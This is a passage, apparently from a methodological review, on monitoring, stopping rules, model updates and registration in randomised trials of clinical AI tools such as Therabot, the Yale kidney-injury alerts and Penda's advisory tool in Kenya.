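The trial tested Therabot together with the staff who monitored it. Staff contacted some participants in crisis, and that contact may have helped them more than the chatbot's messages did. The results therefore do not show what would happen if a company offered the same chatbot without supervision. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health, and that a study team must be able to intervene, possibly immediately.

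That would be expensive to provide on a large scale. At the trial's rates, 100,000 users would send about 25 million messages in eight weeks and need about 470 interventions a day. Staff would also have to work through the night, since Jacobson's team found that chatbot use rose at times when people tend to feel unwell, including the middle of the night. Checking messages after the chatbot has sent them shortens the time in which a person might act on bad advice, but it does not stop them from reading it.

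Monitoring takes less of clinicians' time if software picks out worrying messages and they read only those. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a pilot that used such a filter, which flagged 8% of participants at least once. A clinician promptly reviewed every alert, and none was serious enough to require a phone call. But the pilot excluded higher-risk people, such as those with suicidal thoughts, who would be the hardest test of the filter.

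The danger is that nobody reads the messages the filter misses. Researchers could measure how many dangerous messages it misses by having staff read every message during a trial while the filter runs silently. They would need many dangerous messages to be confident in the filter. If a trial had 15 safety concerns, as Therabot's did, and the filter caught them all, it could still miss as many as 18% of such concerns in the long run.

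Therabot's error rate is also becoming out of date, because Therabot ran on adapted versions of Falcon-7B and Llama 2, language models that are several generations old. A newer model may make fewer or different mistakes. In July 2026 Therabot was still in beta testing, with further trials finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Jacobson and Heinz, who have founded a company to bring Therabot into use, were still calling for clinicians to oversee such tools.

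### How common monitoring is

There appears to be no published count of clinical AI trials that have had a DSMB. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, has a field for whether a trial has one, but the FDA notes that it is optional, so a count from the registry would be incomplete.

The closest evidence comes from mental health. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies from 11 countries. Most of the chatbots had some technical safeguard, but human oversight during use was limited and few studies monitored adverse events systematically. Plans for referring people in crisis were mostly underdeveloped. Recorded failures included chatbots missing suicidal thoughts and giving inaccurate clinical information.

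The studies ranged from prototype tests to randomised trials, so these findings do not give a rate for trials alone. They may also make the field look better than it is, because Olisaeloka and colleagues included only studies that reported something about safety.

Some trials can reasonably run without a board. Trials of clinical AI often measure diagnostic performance, and many of those would not need a board under the FDA's 2006 guidance. Failing to plan any safety outcomes is harder to justify, since these need no committee and take little extra work if the hospital already records deaths and admissions. Even well-monitored trials can neglect them. The Kenyan trial had a board and counted deaths towards its main outcome, but Agweyu and colleagues added their separate comparison of deaths and hospital admissions only after the trial.

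## Stopping rules

A monitoring board that sees more deaths in the AI arm has to decide whether the gap is large enough to act on. More patients may die if the board waits for certainty, but it will end trials of useful tools by mistake if it reacts to every early gap. Many trials therefore set stopping boundaries before they start. These usually guide the board without binding it, so it may recommend continuing after a result crosses a boundary, or stopping before one does.

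### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Statisticians measure a gap between two arms against the gaps that chance alone would typically produce. The result is called z. For arms of n₁ and n₂ patients with event rates p₁ and p₂, and a combined rate of p:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If the tool has no effect, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5% of trials, which corresponds to the usual threshold of P < 0.05.

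The 5% false-positive rate applies to a single look at the data. As a trial enrols patients, its estimate fluctuates around the true effect, most widely early on, when there are few events. *Truncated studies*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with a simulated trial in which neither treatment is better. If a board tests such a trial repeatedly, it is more likely to see a striking result by chance. With evenly spaced looks at P < 0.05, the probability of at least one false positive is about 8% for two looks, 13% for four and 19% for ten. The probability rises more slowly than the number of looks because each look reuses the earlier data.

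### Boundaries for benefit

The simplest way to limit false positives from repeated analyses is the Haybittle-Peto boundary. The board recommends stopping early only if z reaches 3 (P of about 0.003), and the final analysis uses the usual threshold of 1.96. Each interim analysis adds at most 0.27 percentage points to the chance of a false positive. Some trials use a stricter threshold for stopping early, P ≤ 0.001 (z of 3.29).

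The O'Brien-Fleming boundary starts very high and falls as data accumulate:

limit for z = C / √t

Here t is the fraction of the planned information collected so far, and C is a constant that depends on the number of looks. For four evenly spaced looks, C is about 2.02.

| Information collected | No correction | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.96 | 3.00 | 4.05 |
| 50% | 1.96 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
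| 75% | 1.96 | 3.00 | 2.34 |
| 100% | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.02 |
| Chance of a false alarm | 13% | Just over 5% | 5% |

O'Brien-Fleming limits assume that the board looks at the data on a fixed schedule. Alpha spending removes that requirement. The researchers choose in advance how quickly to spend the 5% as the trial proceeds, for instance by the formula 0.05 × t³, where t is the fraction of the trial completed. The board has then spent 0.6 percentage points halfway through the trial and 2.1 at three quarters. At each look, a statistician calculates the limit from the part of the 5% that has become available since the last one. The board can add a look if recruitment runs faster than expected. But if it adds one because the latest difference between the groups looks interesting, the 5% guarantee no longer strictly holds.

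Strict limits on stopping early for benefit matter because a trial that stops when its results look especially good will usually exaggerate the effect. Sensible Medicine, a medical newsletter, summarises a review led by Dirk Bassler of 91 trials that stopped early for benefit. The exaggeration was worst in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events. In 62% of comparisons, similar trials that ran to completion found no significant effect. The Kenyan trial had 196 treatment failures in total, so its result would have deserved little trust if it had stopped early for benefit.

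### Stopping because success is unlikely

A board can also recommend stopping for futility, when a trial has little chance of showing a benefit. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far and an assumed true effect:

conditional power = Φ[(z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t)]

Φ converts a z value into a probability, and θ is the z value expected at the end of the full trial if the assumed effect is real.

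For example, at the interim analysis of the second Yale trial, Wilson and colleagues had 1,980 of an eventual 5,060 patients, so t was 0.39. The result slightly favoured the alert (P = 0.30, or z of about 1.04). If the alert's true effect equalled the observed effect, θ was about 1.66 and conditional power was 35%. Futility limits are often around 10% or 20%, so continuing was reasonable, although the final result was not significant.

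Rare outcomes can make a trial futile even when the treatment works. *The STOP COVID 2 Study* reports a drug trial in which the researchers expected 16.5% of patients to get worse, but only 5% had done so after 527 of a planned 880 had enrolled. Even assuming that the drug halved the risk, the conditional power (the chance that the completed trial would show a statistically significant benefit, given the data so far) was 5%. Reaching adequate power would have taken several thousand patients, so the researchers stopped the trial. A trial of clinical AI can easily have the same problem, because deaths and admissions are rare in most clinics.

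Futility rules suit unvalidated models less well than drugs. A drug company can abandon a drug that shows no benefit, but a hospital may already be using the model or may adopt it to save staff time, so it still needs to know whether the model causes harm. *Implementation of coordinated spontaneous awakening and breathing trials*, the protocol for a trial of remote feedback to intensive care staff, sets O'Brien-Fleming limits at about 12 and 24 months but has no futility rule, because the trial would provide useful information even without a significant difference. Stopping for futility can also lead researchers to misjudge the size of an effect, since these trials end when the results happen to look poor (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020, *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*).

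The extra deaths in the first Yale trial occurred at its two non-teaching hospitals, neither of which had enrolled a patient by the halfway analysis. If the trial had stopped for futility at that point, nobody would have discovered the higher death rate with alerts, but patients at those hospitals would also have been spared the alerts. About 27 more patients in the alert group there died than the usual-care death rate would predict.

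### Why harm limits are often looser

In the first Yale trial, Wilson and colleagues advised the hospitals to stop if the interim analysis gave P ≤ 0.001 for benefit (z = 3.29) or P ≤ 0.005 for harm (z = 2.81). With about 1,500 patients in each arm at that point, the benefit limit would have been crossed if the main outcome was about five percentage points less common with alerts, and the harm limit if it was about four points more common. Wilson and colleagues tightened the final test to P ≤ 0.04. The three thresholds add up to 0.046, so the overall chance of a false positive result stays below 5%.

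Stopping a trial for benefit requires stronger evidence than stopping it for harm because the two mistakes have different consequences. If a board wrongly stops for benefit, hospitals may adopt a useless tool on inflated evidence. If it wrongly stops for harm, patients go back to the care they would have had anyway, and the main loss is the knowledge the trial would have produced. A board also does not need to prove that an unproven tool is dangerous before it stops exposing people to it.

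Some trials plan to stop early only for harm. *Rationale, study design, and analysis plan of the Alveolar Recruitment for ARDS*, a protocol for testing a way of ventilating failing lungs, set the limit at a rise in deaths with P < 0.01, in all patients or in any subgroup. The protocol describes this as evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt". That overstates the evidence, because if the board examined ten separate subgroups and the treatment had no effect, at least one would cross the limit about one time in 20 at each interim analysis.

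A stopping rule that ends a trial on weak evidence of harm makes less sense for software that many hospitals already use. In a trial of kidney-injury alerts, for example, such a rule would protect the trial's patients, but other hospitals would keep using the alerts with no better idea of whether they were dangerous.

### Fewer patients' worth of information

All of these limits depend on how much information the trial has collected, which can differ from the number of patients. For deaths and other events, the amount of information depends mainly on how many events have occurred. In cluster-randomised trials, the design effect reduces the information that a given number of patients provides.

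Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 for the Kenyan trial, so their target of 9,000 patients carried as much information as 6,000 independent patients. An analysis that ignored the design effect would overstate z by about 22% (the square root of 1.5 is 1.22). If such an analysis appeared to reach the Haybittle-Peto limit of 3, the correctly calculated z would be about 2.4, which is fairly weak evidence after several interim analyses.

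The loss of information is smaller early on if all the clinicians start together, because each has seen few patients. After 1,000 patients, the Kenyan clinicians had seen about ten each, and the design effect was about 1.05. Halfway through recruitment it would have been about 1.25, and the trial would have had about 60% of its final information instead of 50%. A statistician who set the O'Brien-Fleming limit by counting patients would have made it stricter than necessary. If clinics join one after another, half the clinics supply roughly half the information.

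### The Yale deaths against the limits

The two non-teaching hospitals can be tested against these limits. Of the patients there, 59 of 379 died with alerts (15.6%) and 33 of 386 without (8.5%), a combined rate of 12.0%:

z = (0.156 − 0.085) / √[0.120 × 0.880 × (1/379 + 1/386)] = 2.98

This gives a P value of about 0.003, which is past the trial's harm limit but just short of z = 3. The result depends on what the board compares and when. In the table, the half-enrolment row and the rows for single hospitals assume the two hospitals' combined death rates.

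| Comparison | z | P | Past the trial's harm limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all 765 patients | 2.98 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Deaths, adjusted for initial differences | 2.4 | 0.02 | No |
| Main outcome, all 765 patients | 2.7 | 0.006 | No |
| Deaths at half that enrolment | 2.1 | 0.035 | No |
| Deaths, larger hospital only (554 patients) | 2.5 | 0.01 | No |
| Deaths, smaller hospital only (211 patients) | 1.6 | 0.12 | No |

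The main outcome, which also counts worsening kidney injury and dialysis, occurred in 24.3% of patients with alerts and 16.3% of those without.

Separate reviews for each hospital would probably not have saved lives if the board had followed the limits mechanically, because at these death rates neither hospital's results alone would have crossed the harm limit. The combined results would have crossed it, but only after about 680 of the 765 patients had enrolled. Stopping then would have kept about 40 patients out of the alert group and prevented perhaps three deaths.

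An earlier review could still have been useful, because when these hospitals had enrolled half their patients, the board would have seen a death rate nearly twice as high with alerts as without. It could have paused recruitment there, asked for case reviews or scheduled another interim review. The trial's overall halfway point came too early for these hospitals, so researchers need to schedule interim reviews by each site's own enrolment. They also need to decide beforehand which hospitals to combine, which outcome to test and whether to adjust the analysis.

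### The cost of looking at every site

Testing each site separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If a board tests each of six hospitals four times at P < 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 55%. For the 16 Kenyan clinics, it would be about 88%. Testing each site only once, at P ≤ 0.005, reduces these chances to 3% and 8%, but a serious problem at a small site can then go undetected, as the Yale figures show.

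A board can start with a single test of whether the effect varies between sites. This test gave P = 0.05 for deaths in the first Yale trial and P = 0.03 for the main outcome in the second, which used only teaching hospitals. Both results are weak evidence that the effect varies, and neither identifies a dangerous hospital.

Another option is to use a statistical model that pulls extreme site results towards the average, as Agweyu and colleagues did for their final results. This produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a dangerous site.

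### What 1,000 Kenyan patients could reveal

Some harms are too rare for any of these limits to help. At the Kenyan trial's rate of 3.4 serious adverse events per 1,000 patients, the board would have had only three or four events to consider at its early review.

Suppose there were four serious events, all among patients whose clinicians had the tool. If the tool had no effect, four events would all fall in the same arm one time in eight, so this would be weak evidence of harm. Crossing the Yale harm limit of P ≤ 0.005 would take at least nine events in the tool arm, even if there were none in the other. If the tool doubled the rate of serious events, the chance of crossing that limit would be less than 1%. It would be about 15% for a fivefold increase and 80% for a tenfold one. These figures ignore clustering, which makes little difference this early, and assume every patient has completed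 follow-up.

Treatment failures were more common, at about 20 per 1,000 patients. But if the tool doubled that rate, the board would typically see about 20 failures in the tool's arm and ten in the other, with a P value of about 0.07.

The review could do much more with information that doesn't depend on rare events. Physicians could read the three or four serious cases closely for signs of bad advice and grade a random sample of the tool's output. If a fault affected 1% of its advice, a sample of 300 pieces would include at least one example 95% of the time. An early review can therefore show that the software works as intended and gives no obviously dangerous advice, but not that serious events are no more common with the tool.

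### Whether advisory software needs a stopping rule

Agweyu and colleagues had no formal rule for stopping early for efficacy, on the grounds that the tool only advised clinicians. This reason is unconvincing, because a clinician's power to reject advice makes harm less likely but doesn't change how a board should interpret a difference in outcomes between the arms.

There were better reasons to omit an efficacy rule. Recruitment lasted only 12 weeks. Half the patients would have enrolled after about six weeks, and their follow-up would have taken another two. By then about two thirds of the patients would have joined, and physicians would still have had to judge which treatments had failed. Stopping early would have kept few patients out of the control arm and produced an unreliable estimate.

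These reasons do not apply to harm. The board could recommend pausing or ending the trial, but Agweyu and colleagues describe no numerical limit that would prompt it to do so. A board using its judgement can weigh a death against several minor problems and respond to dangers that nobody foresaw. But people can explain away bad results after seeing them, particularly when a sponsor is keen to continue. A limit agreed in advance makes that harder and still leaves room for judgement.

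Like the Kenyan researchers, Walker, French and colleagues (2022) set "no pre-determined stopping rules" for their trial at Vanderbilt University's children's hospital, described in *Use of a real-time risk-prediction model to identify pediatric patients at risk*. The model estimates each child's risk of a blood clot. For children at higher risk in the intervention arm, blood specialists review the record and may recommend a drug to prevent clots. Three doctors review safety every six months and can meet sooner if needed. The researchers originally expected to enrol 15,000 patients in a year, so about half would have joined before the first scheduled review.

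A harm limit would have been easy to write for that trial, because drugs that prevent clots can cause bleeding and the researchers were already recording bleeding in both arms. In most trials of advisory software, a reasonable minimum is a numerical limit for the most plausible serious harm, even if there is no limit for benefit.

### Limits on the model itself

A model can become unsafe long before a difference in deaths appears, so researchers can set limits on its output and data as well as on patients' outcomes. The table gives illustrative limits for the sepsis trial, but each hospital would have to choose its own.

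| Trigger | Example of a limit | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|
| One flagrantly dangerous output | A confirmed tenfold overdose | The doctor on call switches the model off |
| Too many unsafe outputs | 11 or more in a weekly sample of 100 | The lead investigator pauses the model |
| Failed inputs | Over 10% of blood results missing for an hour | The engineer on duty switches the model off |
| Sudden change in alerts | Twice the usual number in a day | The engineer investigates and can switch it off |
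| Poor calibration | Sepsis cases 25% above or below the forecast | The investigator consults the monitoring board |

Checking these limits repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. In Kenya, reviewers rated 4.2% of the advice attached to red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. If that were the normal rate and the team paused the tool whenever a weekly sample of 100 contained more than five such outputs, there would be a false alarm about one week in four, and almost certainly at least one during a 12-week trial. If the team paused only at 11 or more, the chance of any false alarm in 12 weeks would fall to about 4%. A single weekly sample would still reach that limit about 90% of the time if the true rate rose to 15%.

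A stopping limit based on calibration should use data from the control arm, where the model runs silently, and needs enough events to distinguish miscalibration from chance. If the model predicts 100 cases of sepsis, chance alone could produce 80 or 120. With only 20 predicted cases, a 25% gap would be very weak evidence of miscalibration.

Staff can check a model's alert rate long before they know patients' outcomes. The Toronto kidney model at first flagged nearly every kidney. Staff could have noticed this within days, without waiting to learn which children needed surgery.

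*Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes an adjustment made during a London trial of alerts about fluid restriction for patients with heart failure. Clinicians received more alerts than expected, so after 20 days the trial's management group stopped the alert from firing when someone opened a patient's chart and kept it only for when they opened the ordering panel. The group could make this change without seeing any outcomes by arm. However, it acted only after noticing the problem, and a limit on alerts per shift, set in advance, might have prompted the change sooner.

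A model should be easy to switch off at any hour, but restarting it should require the lead investigator's approval and, after a serious problem, the monitoring board's advice. Hospitals also need a plan for what replaces the model while it is off. In the Korean trial of cardiac arrest prediction, the software replaced conventional warning scores, so switching it off without restoring them could have left patients less protected than before the trial. Patients who enrol during a pause should stay in their assigned arm for the analysis, since removing them could make the arms less comparable.

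### AI trials that stopped early

Early stops because of bad results appear to be rare. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Trial Factors Associated With Completion of Clinical Trials Evaluating AI*, searched the American trial registry in December 2023 and found 536 trials of AI that had either finished or ended prematurely. Of these, 51 were incomplete. The published breakdown of reasons covers 50 of them:

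| Reason | Trials |
|---|---|
| Administrative problems | 22 |
| Too few participants | 13 |
| Poor interim results | 3 |
| Other | 12 |

The most common administrative problems were logistics, in eight trials, and lack of funding, in seven. One trial lacked ethics approval.

Researchers gave poor interim results as the reason for only three of the 536 trials (0.6%). That category covers both harm and lack of benefit. Some of the incomplete trials had been withdrawn, which on this registry means that they never enrolled anyone.

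The low figure is weak evidence that AI tools are safe. Many of the trials tested diagnostic software, and the registry entries often did not state whether participants were randomised. A trial can stop for harm only if someone compares the arms while it is running, and small or fast trials may finish before anyone does.

Passing an interim review does not prove safety either. MedTech Dive reported that an interim safety analysis of the Swedish mammography trial MASAI found no loss of cancer detection and a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. The investigators concluded that the procedure was safe, and the trial continued towards its primary endpoint. The number of cancers found at screening is a useful early check, but it does not show how many dangerous cancers the screening missed. Those are found only later, when women develop symptoms or return for their next mammogram.

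## When the model changes during the trial

A team that finds a fault during a trial will often want to fix the model and continue. Models also change when nothing is wrong, because developers retrain them on new data, engineers edit a language model's standing instructions, and vendors withdraw old versions. Google's researchers moved AMIE to a different language model halfway through their Boston study. A trial estimates the effect of one intervention, so its result is hard to interpret if earlier and later patients had different software.

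### Locked models, updates, fixes and continual learning

| | What the trial estimates | Ethics approval | What participants agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked model | The effect of that version | The original approval covers it | The software they were told about |
| Planned update | An average over the versions | Covers the update if the committee approved it in advance | Includes the update if the consent form mentioned it |
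| Emergency fix | The effect of a model that was faulty for a time | The team can act at once, then must report | They may need to hear about the fault |
| Model that keeps learning | The effect of a learning process | The committee can approve only the rules for learning | They need to know that the software changes as it runs |

Locking the model gives the clearest result, so it should be the default. But drift can still make a locked model less accurate, and no team should leave a dangerous fault in place to keep the trial's results easier to interpret.

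A planned update is easiest to defend if the protocol states when it will happen, what data the developers will use and what tests the new version must pass. The developers should not know the outcomes in each arm, because they could then tune the model to the trial's results.

In an emergency, switching the model off is usually safer than repairing it, because nobody has tested the repair. American ethics rules let researchers remove an immediate hazard without prior approval, but other changes to approved research generally need the ethics committee's agreement first. If the trial has a waiver of consent, the committee must also check that the risk is still minimal after the change.

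### Which changes need approval first

eCFR's *Supplemental applications* contains the American rules for trials of significant-risk devices. The sponsor normally needs the FDA's approval before it changes the investigational plan, with three exceptions. It can depart from the plan immediately to protect a patient in an emergency, but must report this within five working days. It can make some changes to the device or protocol if it notifies the FDA within five working days of making them. It can report minor changes, for example to labelling or monitoring procedures, in the annual report.

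A device change qualifies for the five-day notice only if it responds to information gathered during the trial and does not significantly alter the device's design or basic principles of operation. The FDA's *Changes or Modifications During the Conduct of a Clinical Investigation* (2001) advises sponsors to start with a risk analysis. If the analysis identifies a new type of risk, the sponsor needs prior approval. If not, the sponsor must still finish testing the changed device before using it. The FDA complained that sponsors often sent a promise to test instead of completing the tests first.

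The guidance is older than modern clinical AI, and its examples are devices such as catheters, stents and pacemakers. Applied to the sepsis model, it would probably work like this:

| Change | Likely route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the model off after a dangerous recommendation | Act now, report within five working days | It protects patients in an emergency |
| Repairing a data feed that loses some blood results | Five-day notice | It adds no new type of risk, if tests confirm the repair |
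| Adding nurses' notes as a new input | Prior approval | The model could make new kinds of error |
| Adding a seventh hospital | Prior approval | The FDA requires it for any new site |
| Clarifying the instructions for staff | Annual report | It makes the model safer to use |

These rules are awkward when a vendor withdraws a language model. The vendor's decision is not information gathered during the trial, so the replacement probably needs prior approval even if it performs just as well. The team has to test the replacement before applying, and the FDA then has 30 days to review the request, so a month's warning from the vendor would be too short.

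Many trials never go to the FDA, so the team and its ethics committee need their own rule. A sensible one is to require a protocol amendment for any change that could alter what a clinician sees about a patient, and only a record for other changes, such as a move to a faster server. The team can check which applies by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases.

### Keeping the versions apart

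A version record should cover everything that affects the output. For the sepsis model, that means the model file, the alert threshold and the software that prepares the inputs. For a language model, it means the vendor's exact version name, the standing instructions, the settings that control how much its answers vary, and any guidelines it can look up. Changing the threshold for a red alert would have made Penda's tool a different intervention, even with GPT-4o unchanged. The software should also label each output with the version and time.

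A team can freeze its own settings but needs the vendor's help to freeze a vendor's model. The team can ask for a dated version that the vendor promises to keep until the trial ends, or use a model it can download and store. Running the same test cases every week may reveal a change the vendor has not announced.

If the model changes, researchers should compare each version with control patients enrolled in the same period. In this invented example, the sepsis trial switches versions halfway through, and each version has the same number of patients.

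| Deaths per 1,000 patients | With the model | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, winter | 100 | 120 |
| Version 2, summer | 80 | 80 |
| Whole trial | 90 | 100 |

Version 1 prevented 20 deaths per 1,000 patients and version 2 prevented none, even though fewer of version 2's patients died. The trial's overall result, 10 deaths prevented per 1,000, is wrong for both versions. A hospital that kept the software because of that result would be using version 2, which had no effect on deaths.

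Even this analysis cannot separate the version from the season, since version 1 might also have done nothing in summer. Randomly assigning some wards to move to version 2 while others keep version 1 would solve that problem, but it would take a large trial. Detecting a difference between two versions that each cover half the patients takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size. In a trial like the Korean one, where hospitals switch to the software one after another, a late update is especially hard to assess because few hospitals are still providing usual care.

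### Change plans agreed with the FDA

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer agree future changes with the FDA once, instead of applying again for each. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), a plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes, such as retraining on more patients or accepting images from a new scanner. The second sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. A plan can include automatic updates, and the FDA suggests setting clear limits on them.

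These plans are of little use for a model in its first trial, because the FDA authorises a plan only when it authorises the device for marketing. Even an authorised plan may not settle how a manufacturer can test a change on people. At a webinar recorded in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a member of an ethics board asked whether studies of such changes were exempt from the investigational device rules. Aneesh Deoras of the FDA replied that it would depend, but that most would probably be of nonsignificant risk.

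The tests in a plan may also measure only accuracy. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and perform no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients. Such tests can block an update that isn't accurate enough, but they can't show whether patients benefit from one that passes.

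Few manufacturers use the plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a provider defines in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that EU device law has no direct equivalent.

A trial team can still use the format. An application for an investigational device exemption must already describe the changes the sponsor expects to make. The team could add a test and a pass mark for each change, then ask the FDA and the ethics committee to approve the whole set before the first patient enrols.

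### Testing a system that adapts

Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) argue in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* that freezing a language model wastes its ability to learn from new data and from its users. They propose dynamic deployment, in which the system can change during the trial. The intervention is the whole system, including the model, the clinicians, the screens they use and the way the system updates itself. Signals such as readmission rates, expert reviews and user feedback would prompt changes, which could include retraining the model, rewriting its instructions, coaching its users or switching to another vendor. Researchers could still compare the system with a control group.

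The obvious objection is that nobody would then know what the trial had tested. If an adaptive system reduced deaths over a year in which it changed 40 times, another hospital could install only the latest version, which few of the trial's patients would have encountered. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that separating the effects of the system's parts may not be feasible, but they consider it unnecessary if patients do better overall.

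That answer is convincing only if the rule for changing the system stays fixed. A trial could estimate the average effect of a rule such as "retrain every month on the past year's records, and release the new version only if it passes these tests", and another hospital could copy that rule, which it could not do with "improve the system whenever feedback suggests it". Rosenthal and colleagues point to early-phase drug trials, which for more than 30 years have adjusted patients' treatment as results came in. But those trials follow an algorithm written in advance, and they typically choose among doses of one drug, a much smaller change than switching to another vendor's model.

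Learning from live care can also make a model worse. If an alert prompts early antibiotics that prevent sepsis, the correct alert can look like a false alarm in the record. After enough of these cases, the model could learn to stop alerting doctors to the patients it helps most. Retraining only on control patients would avoid this, but would leave out about half the data. Learning from clinicians' reactions can cause a similar problem. In Kenya, clinicians often failed to follow sound advice, so a tool that learnt from what they accepted might have learnt to withhold that advice.

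*Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* also warns that an update could reach patients before anyone has validated it. Rosenthal and colleagues would not use dynamic deployment everywhere, because they think the risks of continual learning may outweigh the benefits in surgical robots and fully autonomous systems. For an unproven model that affects urgent treatment, a locked version with a few planned updates is the better choice, because the monitoring board can at least tell which version its data come from.

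### Reusing patients from an earlier trial

If every new version needs a full trial, most versions will never get one. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called BRIDGE that reuses some of the data from the previous trial. It is for models that flag high-risk patients for a further step, such as an extra scan. In the design the paper examines most closely, a trial enrols only flagged patients and randomises them to the extra step or to standard care.

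1. Researchers run the new model on the stored data of patients from the earlier trial.
2. They pick out the patients whom both models flag. The new model would have led to the same decision for these patients, so the researchers reuse their results from both arms.
3. They recruit and randomise new patients whom only the new model flags. If the earlier trial had too few patients whom both models flag, they recruit more of those as well.
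4. They estimate the effect of the extra step separately in the two groups.
5. They average the two effects, weighting each by its group's share of all the patients the new model flags.

For example, suppose the old model also flags 46.6% of the patients the new model rates as high-risk. If scanning prevents eight advanced cancers per 1,000 patients in that group and four per 1,000 in the remaining 53.4%, the overall effect is 0.466 × 8 + 0.534 × 4, or about 5.9 per 1,000.

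When Mirai, a model that predicts breast cancer, and its predecessor each flagged the 5% of real mammograms with the highest risk, their selections overlapped by 46.6%. Nercessian and colleagues then simulated a trial of MRI scans for women flagged by Mirai. A conventional trial would need 20,392 women. Reusing data from 9,503 women in a completed trial of the predecessor would leave 10,889 to recruit and save about $2.85 million on MRI scans. The earlier trial was simulated too, so nobody has yet shown these savings in practice.

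BRIDGE might not save any time. Women whom only Mirai flags make up 53.4% of all the women it flags, so finding 10,889 of them requires screening as many women as finding 20,392 from the whole flagged group. If the hospitals enrol every eligible woman, recruitment takes just as long.

The savings also depend on how similar the models are. In breast cancer, heart disease and sepsis, successive models trained to predict the same outcome shared 47% to 65% of their high-risk cases. But Mirai shared only 2.5% with an older model trained to assess breast density.

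Reusing an earlier trial's results is valid only if its patients would have had the same outcomes in the new trial. The two trials must therefore have similar patients, outcome measures, treatments and compliance with the model. For instance, if more high-risk women now take tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer, the old results may overstate how many cancers there are to prevent.

BRIDGE also assumes that a flag has the same effect whichever model produces it. But Chen and Oberst (2025) argue in *Just Trial Once* that doctors who have seen many false alarms may ignore a correct alert, yet act on the same alert from a model they trust. The assumption is reasonable if the trial's protocol sends every flagged woman in one arm for a scan. It would fail for a tool like Penda's, whose advice clinicians often ignored. It is also hard to say when two pieces of free-text advice are the same.

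Chen and Oberst's own method accounts for doctors' trust in the model, but gives a range instead of a single estimate. It assumes that, for the same output, a more accurate model never leads to worse outcomes, and that a patient with no alert does as well as one whose doctor has no model. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, doctors might become less watchful when a model they trust gives no alert. Researchers can check for this in a trial that includes two models by comparing patients for whom both gave the same output, so Chen and Oberst recommend testing more than one model at a time.

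The range can be too wide to be useful. Suppose 5% of patients get an alert from a new version but would have had none from any model in the trial. The trial has no data on how an alert affects these patients, so their survival rate could in principle be anything from 0% to 100%. The range for overall survival is then at least five percentage points wide, which is too wide to detect an effect of one or two points.

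### When the tested model is already obsolete

Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that many language-model trials report on a model family that its developer no longer updates. The results still show what that model did for the patients in the trial, but how far they apply to a successor depends on why the tool helped or failed.

A tool that failed for reasons other than its model's accuracy is likely to fail again after the model is updated. The Yale alert already applied the definition of kidney injury correctly, so a more accurate version could hardly have changed the result. In Kenya, a better language model would not by itself have made clinicians follow sound advice. But if a tool failed because its advice was poor, the old result is a much weaker reason to reject its successor.

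A good trial result may not carry over to a new version of the model either, even a more accurate one. A new sepsis model could catch 90 cases in 100 where the old one caught 80, yet save fewer lives if the extra cases are obvious and it misses subtle ones that the old model caught. Evidence on rare harms carries over least, because a new version can make mistakes that the old one never made.

The control group's results stay useful for longer because they do not depend on the model. The next team can use them to decide how large its trial should be, since they show how common the outcome is and how much patients of the same clinician resemble one another.

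In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) recommend monitoring models in use to decide when they need formal re-evaluation. El Arab and colleagues found few studies of how models perform in live use, and these came mainly from high-income settings and disproportionately from radiology, so they offer little guidance for other settings and specialties.

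Fosset and colleagues favour adaptive platform trials, in which researchers add new arms and drop old ones under one protocol. Each version of a model could be a separate, locked arm, with control patients from the same months. The team would not have to set up a new trial for every version, but each version would still need enough patients of its own, and a vendor could withdraw it before enough had enrolled.

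## How these trials are registered and reported

Before adopting a model because of a trial, a hospital needs to know which version the researchers tested, what they had planned to measure and whether any patients were harmed. Many published trials of clinical AI leave out at least some of this information.

### What should be public, and when

Registering a trial means entering its plan in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. The entry carries a date, so readers can check whether the researchers changed the main outcome after seeing the results. This matters because trials with an unfavourable main result often report a significant improvement in some other outcome, as eight of 16 did in Han and colleagues' review.

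| Stage | What should be public | What an AI trial should add |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first patient | Registration, protocol and analysis plan | Model version, rules for input data, plan for finding errors |
| During the trial | Dated changes to the plan | Dated changes to the model |
| After the trial | Results for every planned outcome, harms in each arm | The model's errors, and how others can get the software |

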